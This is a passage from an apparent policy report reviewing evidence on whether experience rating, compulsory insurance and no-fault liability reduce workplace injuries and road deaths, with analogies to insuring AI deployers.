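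Employers may also have been responding to the injuries themselves. A manager who has watched several workers get hurt might buy better machine guards whatever happens to the premium. The comparison group had no such bad year, so it cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. But the study would not count improvements that employers made before their premiums rose, which would make the estimate too low.

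Zhang and colleagues also looked only at events that should make employers more careful, and did not test what happens when an X-Mod falls, although a discount might make some employers relax. The comparison group included employers that had just moved from a penalty to a discount. If those employers relaxed, the penalised employers would look better by contrast. By the third year, the chance of having any claim had fallen by 2.8 percentage points among penalised employers and risen by 1.9 points in the comparison group, so some of the gap came from the comparison group getting worse.

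WCIRB runs the system it was evaluating, so these choices deserve some suspicion. But it published its coefficients and standard errors, so outsiders can see that the 17 percent figure is weak. The 8 percent figure is stronger, but it is best read as the most that a large premium increase achieved, since part of it may come from employers reacting to their own accidents.

The response varied by industry. Construction firms had a 15 percent larger fall in claims by the third year. The differences in manufacturing and hospitality were about 5 percent and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that construction firms care more about their X-Mod because some projects accept bids only from contractors whose X-Mod is below a set level. An X-Mod of 125 percent or more may also bring an inspection from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator. In construction, the X-Mod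 is therefore used as a safety score as well as to set premiums, and losing a contract could cost a builder far more than a higher premium.

The effect of employer size was less clear. Averaged over three years, the difference in claims was 8 percent for medium-sized employers, 5 percent for large ones and 2 percent for small ones (those with payrolls under $360,000). Zhang and colleagues think that small firms may lack the money for safety improvements, while large ones may already pay much of their own losses through big deductibles. The estimates for small employers are too imprecise to rule out the 6 to 9 percent that CHSWC reported. If small firms do respond least, that would weaken the main economic argument for mandates, under which the biggest gains should come from firms that can't pay for the harm they do.

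Some employers may not know how much an injury will cost them until their premiums rise. Under experience rating in the Netherlands, an employer's disability insurance premium can rise when its staff go onto long-term benefits. Using data for 2000 to 2002, the economist Koning found that 15 percent fewer workers went onto disability benefits in the year after such a rise, which suggests that employers had not understood the system beforehand. A more recent Dutch study, *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?*, found that experience rating had no significant effect on whether employers adapted the work of long-term sick employees. One possible explanation it gives is employers' low awareness of experience rating. Another is that after nine months of sick leave, employers have already done most of what they are going to do.

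### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

All the California results are based on claims, so a small amount of claim suppression might explain them. If 60 of every 100 injured workers normally file, persuading five of those 60 not to file would cut claims by 8 percent, as much as preventing eight of the 100 injuries.

Many injured workers already don't claim compensation, and interviews in *Injury and Return to Work Among Maritime Workers in British Columbia, Canada* give some of the reasons. One worker described going to a clinic for "a stitch or two" and carrying on without a claim. Another had worked through a twisted ankle because there was no alternative at sea. Fishermen had a financial reason not to claim, because time on workers' compensation does not count towards the unemployment benefits they rely on between seasons.

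None of those reasons has anything to do with the employer's premium, and under-reporting undermines the California studies only if it increases when premiums start to follow claims. If 40 percent of injured workers fail to claim both before and after experience rating begins, an 8 percent fall in claims still reflects an 8 percent fall in injuries. Employers certainly have a motive to discourage claims once their premiums depend on them. They can offer bonuses for accident-free months, pay a doctor's bill themselves or let it be known that people who claim don't get promoted. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* points out that injury statistics ultimately depend on workers reporting what happened to them, so these practices would also distort the records that could expose them.

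Neuhauser and colleagues tried to detect claim suppression from the average cost of the remaining claims. Employers can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a broken back, and they have little reason to hide an expensive injury because they need the insurer to pay for it. If employers were suppressing claims, cheap claims would disappear and the average cost of the rest would rise.

Suppose 100 claims consist of 70 minor ones costing $1,000 each and 30 serious ones costing $30,000 each. The average is $9,700. If employers hide eight of the minor claims, the average rises by about 8 percent, to almost $10,500. If they instead prevent eight injuries in the usual mix of minor and serious, the average stays at $9,700. Neuhauser and colleagues found that the average stayed the same, and concluded that experience rating had made workplaces safer and had not merely changed what employers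 reported. CHSWC was more cautious, saying that wider experience rating would reduce injuries "without substantially increasing claim under-reporting".

This is good evidence against the simplest form of suppression, where an employer only hides minor claims. But an employer can also reduce the cost of expensive claims by disputing whether an injury happened at work, challenging a doctor's opinion or bringing an injured worker back early to a desk job. Hiding minor claims raises the average cost of a claim and reducing the cost of expensive ones lowers it, so an employer that did both might leave the average unchanged. The cost of injuries also varies so much that a rise of a few percent would be hard to detect.

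Zhang and colleagues made a similar argument from lost-time claims, which are harder to hide because the worker is visibly absent. These fell by more than claims in general. But an employer can avoid a lost-time claim by giving the worker light duties the next morning, and the injury then appears only as a medical claim. This can explain only part of the result, because it would not reduce the total number of claims, which also fell.

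Many injured workers are better off returning to work early, so bringing them back isn't necessarily a trick. Researchers distinguish primary prevention, which stops injuries, from secondary prevention, which limits the harm injuries do afterwards. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, looked for both in the records of 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007, a period that included a 2004 change in the province's experience rating. They used seven measures of health and safety because a single count of claims can't separate the two. When AI systems injure members of the public, only primary prevention has an obvious equivalent, because a company that injures a pedestrian can't shorten her absence from a job with another employer by giving her lighter work.

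An employer can also improve its claims record by contracting out dangerous work. If a builder stops employing roofers and hires a subcontractor, the roofers' injuries no longer count on the builder's record. If the subcontractor is large enough to have an X-Mod, it now has the incentive to prevent those injuries. If it is too small, the incentive disappears, and the builder's record improves even though the work is no safer. A hospital could do something similar by hiring an outside firm to run its riskiest AI system. Legislators could limit this by making both companies responsible, or by applying experience rating to smaller ones.

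In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied workplace deaths, the hardest injuries to hide. They reasoned that more generous state benefits make each death more expensive for employers whose premiums follow their claims. If this gives employers a reason to be careful, states with more generous benefits should have fewer deaths, and Moore and Viscusi found that they did. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the death rate in American workplaces would be more than 20 percent higher.

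Their estimate is important because claim suppression can hardly explain it. But it measures the effect of the whole system, including the employer's duty to pay benefits, not just experience rating. States that pay generous benefits may also differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce safety laws. The 20 percent and the 6 to 9 percent from California are therefore not estimates of the same thing. Together they make it likely that some of the fall in claims is real, but we can't tell from them how much.

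### What insurers do when no rule requires it

Neuhauser and colleagues tested whether insurers charge dangerous employers more without being told to when insurance is compulsory. They looked at employers too small to have an X-Mod. Insurers can still adjust these employers' premiums, for instance by giving or withdrawing a discount, or by moving a customer to a sister company that charges higher rates. The researchers therefore compared what each employer paid with the premium expected from its payroll and type of work.

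After a $10,000 claim in the previous three years, an employer with an experience modification (X-Mod) paid about 15.6 percent more than the standard premium, while an unrated employer paid about 0.5 percent more. The insurers, the kind of claim and the insurance mandate were the same, and the difference came from a rule that forced insurers to take past claims into account for employers with an X-Mod.

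The information insurers ignored was useful. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2020 WCIRB analysis found that past claims predicted future ones about as well just below the threshold as just above it. Insurers may have ignored past claims because of competition. If one insurer raises a small employer's premium after a claim, the employer can switch to another that doesn't ask about it, and an $8,000 policy may not be worth much investigation. A compulsory X-Mod solves this problem because it follows the employer to every insurer.

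CHSWC concluded in 2013 that the state would have to act if it wanted more small employers to be experience-rated. Neuhauser had said much the same in Jones's 2012 report on the research, *Study Finds X-Mods Improve Safety*. CHSWC recommended that California's insurance commissioner consider lowering the threshold for experience rating, and repeated the recommendation in its 2014 report, according to WorkCompCentral. Its preliminary estimate was that the employers brought into the system would have 7 to 11 percent fewer claims and 10 to 15 percent lower losses.

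It also warned that premiums that jump from year to year are hard on a small business. The researchers had found that reporting one claim could increase a newly rated employer's premium by a surprisingly large amount, and people buy insurance partly to avoid such swings in cost. But an increase small enough to be harmless is also small enough for the employer to ignore. Anyone designing experience rating for small AI deployers would face the same conflict.

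The finding about unrated employers is probably the most useful one here for AI policy. It suggests that if the law required deployers to carry insurance, small ones could still pay nearly flat premiums even after they had injured someone. In economic theory, such premiums do little to encourage care. A legislator who wants to avoid this might have to require insurers to share claims records and use them to set premiums, as California does for employers.

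### Premiums compared with inspections and fines

Even if injuries really do fall by 6 to 9 percent, another policy might reduce them more. A 2007 review by Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that government citations and fines do so at the firms that receive them. A 2012 update by Tompa, Cullen and McLeod again found moderate evidence for experience rating. These ratings reflect how many sound studies agreed, so strong evidence doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

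California requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries and to carry it out by training staff and investigating accidents. CHSWC reported on an evaluation of this requirement by the research organisation RAND and others. It found that the rate of recordable injuries fell by an average of 26 percent in the year after state inspectors cited an employer for failing to carry out specific parts of the programme. Citations merely for lacking the written document had no effect.

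Judging by their X-Mods and earlier injury rates, employers without a written safety program had been safer to begin with than employers with no violations at all. Those that failed to train workers or investigate accidents had been more dangerous. An insurer that gave discounts for having a written AI safety policy could easily reward deployers that were no safer than others.

The 26 percent is much larger than any reliable estimate for experience rating, but it applies to far fewer firms. Only a small share of inspections led to the citations that reduced injuries, while experience rating applies to every employer above the threshold every year, without an inspection. If the firms are alike, a 6 percent reduction in injuries at 1,000 firms prevents more injuries than a 26 percent reduction at 50. However, inspectors can find a missing guard before anyone is hurt, whereas an X-Mod changes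 only after a claim.

In California, insurance records already help Cal/OSHA decide which construction firms to inspect. An X-Mod above 125 percent can lead to an inspection. This uses what insurers know without relying on premiums alone to change a firm's behaviour, but it also gives the firm another reason to hide claims.

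## Drivers whose premiums follow their record or their monitored driving

Car insurance offers cleaner evidence than workers' compensation. The same person usually drives the car and pays the premium, insurers set out in advance how much a claim will raise that premium, and there are millions of policyholders. The American customers studied in Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) averaged about one liability claim every ten years, but at that rate a million drivers would file about 100,000 a year. Drivers can't easily hide these claims, because the other people in the collision usually want to be paid.

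The law already required these drivers to carry insurance. Like the California research on employers, these studies therefore measure the effect of pricing rather than the effect of the mandate.

### Careful driving or careful drivers

Drivers with high premiums have more accidents than drivers with low ones because insurers charge bad drivers more. The high premiums may still make those drivers more careful than they would otherwise be. Similarly, if people with generous cover crash more often, the cover may have made them careless (moral hazard) or careless people may have bought more of it (selection). A researcher who looks at policyholders only once can't tell which.

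Premiums that rise after a claim help researchers test whether premiums affect driving, because they change the incentives of a driver who is otherwise the same. Suppose a driver pays €400 a year and each at-fault claim raises the premium by 25 percent. The first claim adds €100 a year and a second would add another €125, so the driver has more to lose after the first. If premiums affect driving, the driver should then become more careful.

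Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, used this idea to study French car insurance, where premiums also rise in proportion. One test of this kind takes drivers with exactly two claims in a year and compares the wait before the first claim with the wait between the first and the second. If a claim doesn't change how people drive, each wait is equally likely to be the longer one. If a claim makes drivers more careful, the second wait tends to be longer. Bad driving shortens both waits, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

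The study of French drivers found no evidence that they responded to their premiums. Economists call this a finding of no moral hazard, because drivers who ignore the cost of a claim won't become careless when an insurer pays it. But few people have two claims in a year, and *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil, 2008) notes that such tests have little power to detect a response when claims are rare. So the French result is only weak evidence that premiums make no difference.

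Their own study used a Dutch insurer whose prices allowed a better test. The insurer put drivers in 20 classes. After a year without a claim, a driver in class 8 moved up to class 9 and paid 45 percent of the base premium. One claim moved the driver down to class 4, at 80 percent, and two claims to class 1, at 120 percent. A third claim did not raise the premium further. For drivers near the top of the scale, a first claim cost fairly little, but a second could double the premium. A claim therefore gave drivers near the top more reason to avoid another, and drivers near the bottom less reason. This difference helps separate the effect of the premium from that of a frightening crash, which might make anyone more careful but is unlikely to make drivers near the bottom less careful.

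Across 123,169 policies and 23,396 at-fault claims, drivers claimed less often when a claim would cost them more. A model that calculated each driver's incentive day by day gave strong evidence of this, but simpler tests were mostly inconclusive.

Some of these drivers were probably claiming less rather than driving better. They could withdraw a claim within six months to protect their discount, and they withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or 7 percent. That is about as large as the entire fall in losses that CHSWC reported when small California employers became experience-rated. The withdrawals don't include damage that drivers paid for without telling the insurer. Abbring and colleagues concluded that at least part of the Dutch response was a change in claiming.

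### Charging for traffic offences

An insurer can reduce this problem by basing premiums on something the policyholder does not report. On 1 December 1992, Quebec's public insurer, which covers all the province's drivers for bodily injury, replaced its flat premium with one based on the demerit points each driver had received for traffic offences in the previous two years. Cover had been compulsory and no-fault since 1978, so the reform changed the price but not the liability rule. Traffic convictions in Quebec were also much more common than accidents involving an injury, at about 17 a year for every 100 drivers compared with 1.4.

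In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011) followed a sample of drivers from 1983 to 1996, starting with 40,000. After the reform, annual convictions per 100 drivers fell from 17.6 to 15.4, a drop of 12.5 percent. Adjusting for drivers' age, sex, location and other characteristics raised the estimated drop to 15 percent.

The reform applied to every driver in the province, so there was no comparison group. Something else may have reduced offences at the same time, or police officers may have given more warnings instead of tickets once they knew that a ticket would also raise the driver's premium. The effect also looks surprisingly large. On average, the reform added only about $12 to the cost of an offence, on top of a typical fine of $130, yet offences fell by 15 percent after this 9 percent increase in the penalty. Pinquet and colleagues thought drivers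 might have overestimated how much an offence would raise their premiums, which could explain the size of the effect.

It is also less certain that the reform prevented crashes, because accidents in Quebec were already declining. Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile*, did find that it reduced accidents as well as offences, and that the points a driver accumulated over two years predicted accidents in the next two.

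Evidence from Quebec, where drivers lost their licence at 15 points, is another reason for caution. Drivers who already had seven points and got two more then committed offences at a 19 percent lower rate, presumably because they were closer to suspension, but their accident risk showed no similar drop. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that some of them may have paid more attention to radar traps without otherwise changing how they drove. If an insurer sets premiums by a proxy for safety, its customers could likewise improve on the proxy without becoming safer.

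### A device in the car

Telematics lets an insurer observe driving directly. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied invited new customers to plug in a device for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and beeped when a driver did something that would worsen their score. Customers got a small discount for joining. After the first six months, the insurer raised or lowered their premiums based on their score, with an average discount of about 7 percent.

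Jin and Vasserman studied data from 2012 to 2016 on more than a million drivers in 22 states. They compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers. Monitored drivers had about 90 fewer claims per 10,000 people, or 23 percent fewer, in the six months with the monitoring device than in later periods. The device was active for only 142 days on average, so they estimated that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30 percent.

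Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up. In the first six months, monitored drivers had about 140 fewer claims per 10,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. People driving more safely under monitoring accounted for 64 percent of this gap, and the rest existed because those who signed up were already safer drivers. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to monitoring would overstate its effect by more than half.

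The 30 percent improvement disappeared when monitoring ended. By then the score had already set the driver's discount, so further careful driving earned nothing extra from the programme. The method compares drivers during monitoring with the same drivers afterwards, so anyone who kept their better habits would look as if they had always driven safely. There may also have been a permanent benefit that the 30 percent doesn't include.

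The average driver would probably improve less. Only about 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the programme, and people who knew they could drive more gently had the most reason to join. Jin and Vasserman also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched.

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied another set of monitoring data from a US insurer. According to an earlier draft by Jin and Vasserman, they found that several kinds of unsafe driving decreased but the amount people drove did not change. This suggests that the safety gain came from more careful driving rather than less driving.

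The insurer also learned much more about drivers' risk from monitoring than it could from claims, which are too rare to separate safe drivers from risky ones as quickly. In the six months after monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers had 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more.

However, a law that made insurers share this information might reduce monitoring. In Jin and Vasserman's model, an insurer forced to publish its monitoring data monitors less, because it has less reason to pay drivers for data that its competitors can use. This problem doesn't arise with the claims records that California's insurers share, since claims happen whether or not anyone pays to collect the data. But a legislator who wanted insurers to monitor AI deployers might have to choose between having the results shared widely and giving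 insurers a reason to collect them.

### When the reward arrives

A randomised trial avoids the problem of safer people choosing to be monitored, because chance decides who gets the incentive. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,020 customers of the American insurer Progressive. An app measured how long they held their phones while driving, and the median at the start was 216 seconds per hour.

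The company randomly divided the customers into six groups for seven weeks. One group got neither feedback nor a reward. Another could earn up to $50 at the end, much as an ordinary telematics policy offers a later discount. Three groups could earn money and also received weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers. Two of these three were paid weekly, and the messages told them how much they had lost by using their phones. (The sixth group received only the messages.)

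The three groups that got both money and messages used their phones 15 to 21 percent less than the group that got neither. For the median driver, this would mean about 32 to 45 fewer seconds of phone use per hour. The delayed $50 alone made no detectable difference, which is a problem for experience rating because its penalty also comes late.

British drivers gave a similar explanation in interviews for *The public health implications of telematic technologies*. Some said that monitoring had not affected them because any saving would come only the following year. One called the monitoring pointless because "I was going to shop around" for another insurer by then. Employers in California cannot escape their X-Mod by switching insurers.

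The Progressive trial also has limits: only 12 percent of the customers invited agreed to take part, the payments were separate from their premiums, and the trial measured phone use instead of crashes. *FEEDBACK trial* is the protocol for a larger randomised trial designed to estimate the effect of personalised feedback and payments on crashes. The design includes four weeks of measurement after the payments stop, to see whether any improvement lasts.

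### From drivers to firms

These schemes worked best when the insurer could observe conduct directly and the driver got feedback quickly. Insurance for many AI deployers could meet both conditions. A delivery robot, for example, can log every hard stop, and an insurer could in principle read the log the same day. Since monitored drivers relapsed, the insurer should probably keep monitoring the robot for as long as it operates.

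But the car insurer could check its scores against the claims of many thousands of monitored drivers. An insurer of hospital AI might have detailed logs but almost no claims, so it wouldn't know which events in the logs predict injuries. It might then reward a hospital for reducing how often doctors override the system, even though those overrides were preventing mistakes.

In a firm, several people also share the decisions that a driver makes alone. If a remote supervisor stops watching a fleet of robots and the premium rises, the company pays the increase, not the supervisor. Managers can pass the incentive on through training or bonuses, but the driver studies don't test whether they would.

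The evidence is weakest for rare disasters. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1 percent chance a year of a serious accident, and monitoring cuts that chance by 30 percent, the expected number of accidents falls from ten a year to seven. But chance alone would often move the total by three, so nobody could confirm the improvement from one year's figures. Confirming it would take many years, and the deployers would have replaced their AI systems several times by then. Car insurers can at least use frequent small collisions to judge whether monitoring works. Data on small collisions helps with disasters only if the same precautions prevent both. A robot that brakes smoothly every day could still have a software fault that sends the whole fleet through red lights.

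## Accident rates after states adopted no-fault schemes and compulsory cover

The studies of California's employers and Quebec's drivers measured the effect of pricing, not of the duty to insure. To measure the effect of that duty, researchers have to look at how accident rates changed when states first imposed it, but legislatures often changed liability or pricing at the same time.

| Reform | Liability for injuries | Duty to insure | Premiums |
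|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on railroad injuries, early 1900s | Employers owed more | Not added | Unchanged |
| US workers' compensation, 1911–1921 | Employers owed more | Usually added | Partly followed the employer's record |
| Compulsory car insurance in US states that kept ordinary lawsuits | Unchanged | Added | Still set by private insurers |
| No-fault car insurance in US states | Drivers owed less | Usually added at the same time | Still set by private insurers |
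| No-fault car insurance in Quebec, 1978 | Drivers owed nothing for injuries | Added | Flat |

States that made car insurance compulsory but kept ordinary lawsuits provide the clearest test of an insurance mandate. The other reforms help show how much of a change in accidents might come from liability or pricing rather than the mandate.

### Factories, railroads and coal mines

Before workers' compensation, even a negligent American employer could avoid paying an injured worker by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident or that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, describe how 43 states replaced these rules with workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. The change raised what the family of a worker who died on the job could expect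 from about half a year's earnings on average to between two and eight years' earnings in most states.

Employers recovered some of this cost by paying non-union workers less. They should still have had a reason to prevent accidents, because a dangerous workplace raised their premiums, while the wages they paid didn't depend on whether anyone got hurt. The new laws led to far more reports of non-fatal injuries, so researchers use deaths to judge the laws' effect on safety.

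The economist Chelius used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940. He counted deaths involving machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened in workplaces, and divided them by the size of each state's labour force. After allowing for state safety regulations, he found that workers' compensation reduced the death rate. Buffum later reanalysed the same data with more control variables. Chelius's method gave the same result, but other methods gave smaller reductions that could have been due to chance.

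Fishback found that the death rate in coal mining was 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. He studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for coal prices, strikes, cutting machines, safety rules and the number of days the mines were open. Buffum put the increase at 19 percent, using slightly different data that he had assembled himself. Fishback and Kantor calculate that a 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 men working an average work year, so 28 percent would mean about one for every 690. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, although mine deaths are hard to overlook.

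Fishback and Kantor think the industries differed because of who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could fit guards over blades and gears, and a foreman could speak to 60 workers in two hours. In a mine, visiting 60 men took a day, and the roof above each of them could become unsafe at any time. The miner could best prevent a roof fall, but he was paid by the ton and lost money whenever he stopped loading coal to set new props. Under the old rules, a miner who took that risk and got hurt would probably receive little or nothing, because the employer could point to his carelessness. Workers' compensation paid him even if he had been careless. Mine owners could have hired enough supervisors to check every room, but paying the claims was cheaper.

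Insurers did much of what supporters of compulsory insurance hope they will do. Private companies and state insurance funds inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines lower premiums. Mine owners responded with first-aid teams and more safety training. Deaths still rose, probably because these measures did too little to protect miners working alone under loose roofs.

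A mandate on AI deployers could fail in a similar way if deployers can't prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. A hospital can tell its nurses to check the doses an AI model recommends, but it can't correct the model. If the nurses can't spot the errors, the hospital may find it cheaper to pay a higher premium than to have a specialist check every dose. The miners' own response is less likely to recur where the victims are bystanders, since few people will be less careful around a delivery robot because they know it is insured.

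These death rates don't show how much of the change came from the new liability and how much from the duty to insure, but other laws of the period help separate the two. Employers' liability laws made it easier for injured workers to sue, without replacing lawsuits with compulsory compensation. Chelius found that these laws also reduced machinery deaths, and Buffum found that the federal law for railroads reduced railroad accidents. In coal mining, employers' liability laws were associated with a 20 percent rise in deaths in Fishback's data and 25 percent in Buffum's. Both coal and machinery deaths therefore moved in the same direction under laws that changed only liability as under workers' compensation. This suggests that the new liability explains much of the change in deaths, and that the duty to insure may have added little.

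### Requiring drivers to insure

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927. By 1975, 22 states had done so, and by 1997, 45 had. Many of them did not change the rules for suing a careless driver.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and Washington DC from 1970 to 1998. To isolate the effect of compulsory insurance, Cohen and Dehejia used only the states and years without any no-fault rules. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 12.9 percent. Checking for insurance when people registered their cars reduced it by another 1.7 points. Many drivers still ignored the law. In 1997 an estimated 30 percent of drivers were uninsured in both Colorado and South Carolina, though South Carolina had required insurance since 1974.

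The effect of compulsory insurance on road deaths was unclear. Deaths were lower after a state made insurance compulsory in the main comparison, but higher in a comparison limited to the four years around each new law, and neither difference was statistically significant. When Cohen and Dehejia separated the law from the methods states used to enforce it, they found that the law itself was associated with more deaths and the enforcement with fewer.

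These mixed results could hide opposite responses among drivers. Those who buy insurance only because the law requires it have less to lose in a crash and may drive less carefully, while those who stay uninsured are now breaking the law and may drive more carefully to avoid being caught.

Cohen and Dehejia tried to measure the response of the newly insured drivers separately. They could not simply compare states with many and few uninsured drivers, since dangerous roads may themselves influence who buys insurance. Instead, they used compulsory insurance laws as an "instrument", something that changes how many people are insured and, by assumption, affects deaths in no other way. The calculation is:

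effect of insurance on deaths = effect of the law on deaths ÷ effect of the law on the number of insured drivers

Cohen and Dehejia estimated from real data that each extra 1 percent of drivers insured raises road deaths by 2 percent. A law would have that effect if, for example, it got another 3 percent of drivers insured and deaths rose by 6 percent as a result. At that rate, a typical compulsory insurance law would increase road deaths by almost 5 percent. They acknowledged that the law might also make the remaining uninsured drivers more careful, but pointed out that this would make their estimate too low.

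There are good reasons to doubt this figure, which would count seriously against a mandate if it were right. With a single law as the instrument, the formula can show that insurance increases deaths only if the law itself increased deaths, and the main comparison did not find that it did. The two calculations must therefore have used different observations or different controls. The figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976 and leave out 1987 and 1988. A result that depends on such choices is fragile. It also lost statistical significance when the researchers looked only at the four years around each law, although this meant discarding about two-thirds of their observations.

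The effect is also implausibly large. If the newly insured drivers had been average, each 1 percent of drivers would have accounted for about 1 percent of deaths. To raise total deaths by 2 percent, they would have had to become three times as dangerous after buying insurance. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who avoid insurance are riskier than average. But even if they were twice as dangerous as average, insurance would have had to double their risk. For comparison, monitoring devices reduced American drivers' claims by about 30 percent.

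Compulsory insurance probably affected some drivers' behaviour, but it could have raised or lowered deaths overall. The evidence does show that a state can require insurance and get more people insured without any obvious improvement in safety.

### Raising the compulsory minimum

A comparison of 48 states from 1982 to 2006 found that when the minimum cover drivers had to buy was 10 percent higher after inflation, road deaths per person were about 1 percent higher. Economic theory predicts this if insurers can't see how carefully people drive.

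Only ten of the states raised their minimums in those 25 years. In the rest, inflation steadily lowered the real value of the minimum while safer cars and roads reduced deaths. The analysis allowed for trends shared by all states, and deaths had not clearly been rising in the ten states before they raised their minimums. But ten states is a small sample, and anything else that slowed their progress on road safety could be mistaken for an effect of insurance.

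The effect is again surprisingly large. Only about 20 percent of drivers carried the minimum, and a small increase would not have affected those who already had more cover. If drivers with minimum cover cause an average share of deaths, the deaths they cause would have to rise by 5 percent to raise the total by 1 percent. The average minimum also already provided about $23,000 for one injured person, while the median jury award in vehicle cases was about $20,000. For more than half of those awards, raising the average minimum would not have reduced what the driver had to pay.

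A higher minimum might therefore make drivers slightly less careful, but this is weak evidence for keeping the minimum low. It is even weaker evidence about companies, whose managers may know exactly how much of a loss their policy would cover.

### No-fault insurance on American roads

In the 1970s, 16 states went further and limited drivers' liability. Under no-fault car insurance, an injured driver's own insurer pays the medical bills, whoever caused the crash. In return, the driver gives up the right to sue over less serious injuries. Each state set the threshold for suing as either an amount of money or a description of how serious the injury had to be. No-fault was meant to pay victims faster and spend less on lawyers, but critics worried that drivers would become careless if nobody could sue them.

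Cohen and Dehejia estimated that no-fault increased road deaths by about 6 percent. Most states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so earlier research had measured the two changes together. Cohen and Dehejia instead compared no-fault states with states where insurance was compulsory but people could still sue. Deaths were higher where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if liability made drivers more careful. But the increase was smaller and not statistically significant in the four years around each change of law.

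They translated the 6 percent into 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year. That is about 6 percent of all American road deaths, so it assumes that every state had no-fault. Fewer than 20 states ever did, so the actual toll would be much lower.

*Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the same research, gives much larger figures: a 10 percent increase and between 5,160 and 6,450 deaths. These figures are inconsistent, since even 5,160 deaths would be almost 13 percent of the roughly 40,000 a year the summary mentions. The summary may have relied on an earlier draft. Both the full 2003 paper and the version Cohen and Dehejia (2004) published in a journal put the increase at 6 percent, so that is the better figure.

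Other researchers have also found an increase in deaths. In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes estimated that strict no-fault laws raised deaths by more than 10 percent. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, using data for 1968 to 1994, found that death rates were 5.5 to 9.9 percent higher under no-fault than they would have been with ordinary lawsuits, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. Their method allowed for the possibility that a state's accident record influenced whether it adopted no-fault.

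Several other studies found no increase. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated Landes's analysis with more years of data and did not reproduce her result. They criticised her for leaving out changes in the drinking age, speed limits and motorcycle helmet laws, any of which could have affected deaths. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran 2001), a study for the research organisation RAND, covered 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault had increased fatal accidents in the 16 states. It also found no relationship between no-fault and a state's overall accident rate or its rate of negligent driving. The overall rate matters because careless driving should cause minor crashes as well as fatal ones.

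The US Department of Transportation reached a similar conclusion in *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident* (Gallo 1984). Gallo divided each state's accident rate per mile before no-fault by its rate afterwards, and compared the 16 no-fault states with the 34 others over the same years. The average difference was under 1 percent for fatal accidents and about 1.5 percent for injury accidents. Individual states varied widely. Injury accidents fell much more in Massachusetts than in the comparison states, but rose in Kentucky.

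### Why the American studies disagree

Gallo reported that his test could detect only a difference of about 7 or 8 percent or more, so his result is consistent with Cohen and Dehejia's estimate that no-fault increased deaths by 6 percent. His result does make Landes's estimate of more than 10 percent harder to believe, at least as an average across all 16 states.

A 6 percent change is hard to detect. A small state with 200 road deaths a year would have 12 more, but its total would often vary by about 14 in either direction by chance. Combining many states and years reduces this problem. But fuel prices, speed limits and drinking laws were also changing in the 1970s, and a small error in allowing for them could hide a 6 percent effect or create a false one.

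The studies also used different comparisons. Gallo compared no-fault states with all the others, whether or not those required insurance. If compulsory insurance and limits on lawsuits affect driving differently, his result mixes the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia avoided this but had to use fewer states and years.

No-fault laws also differed in how much they restricted lawsuits. The share of damages for which victims could not sue ranged from 48 percent in Massachusetts to 79 percent in Hawaii, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A researcher who treats all no-fault laws as the same would underestimate the effect of the strict ones.

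van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, examined existing reviews of the evidence, including two on car accidents. They concluded that the research does not settle whether liability makes drivers more careful. That seems right, though an increase in deaths of a few percent is more likely than a decrease. Several of the studies that took most care to separate no-fault from other influences found an increase, and the failures to find one are mostly compatible with a small one.

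Even a small effect needs explaining, because most drivers were already insured before no-fault. When an insured driver injured someone, the insurer normally paid, so abolishing the lawsuit would save the driver much less than it saved the insurer. Drivers could still lose money if their premiums rose after a crash they caused, or if a victim won more than the policy's limit. They might also have had to pay for their own injuries in such a crash, which no-fault insurance would cover. Removing liability probably affects an insured person mainly through these remaining costs.

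### What happened when premiums became flat

Quebec went much further in 1978 than any American no-fault law by abolishing lawsuits over traffic injuries. A public insurer began to cover all drivers for these injuries at a flat premium. Gaudry estimated that fatal accidents rose by 7 percent after the reform and accidents with injuries by almost 32 percent. Devlin estimated a rise of about 10 percent in both.

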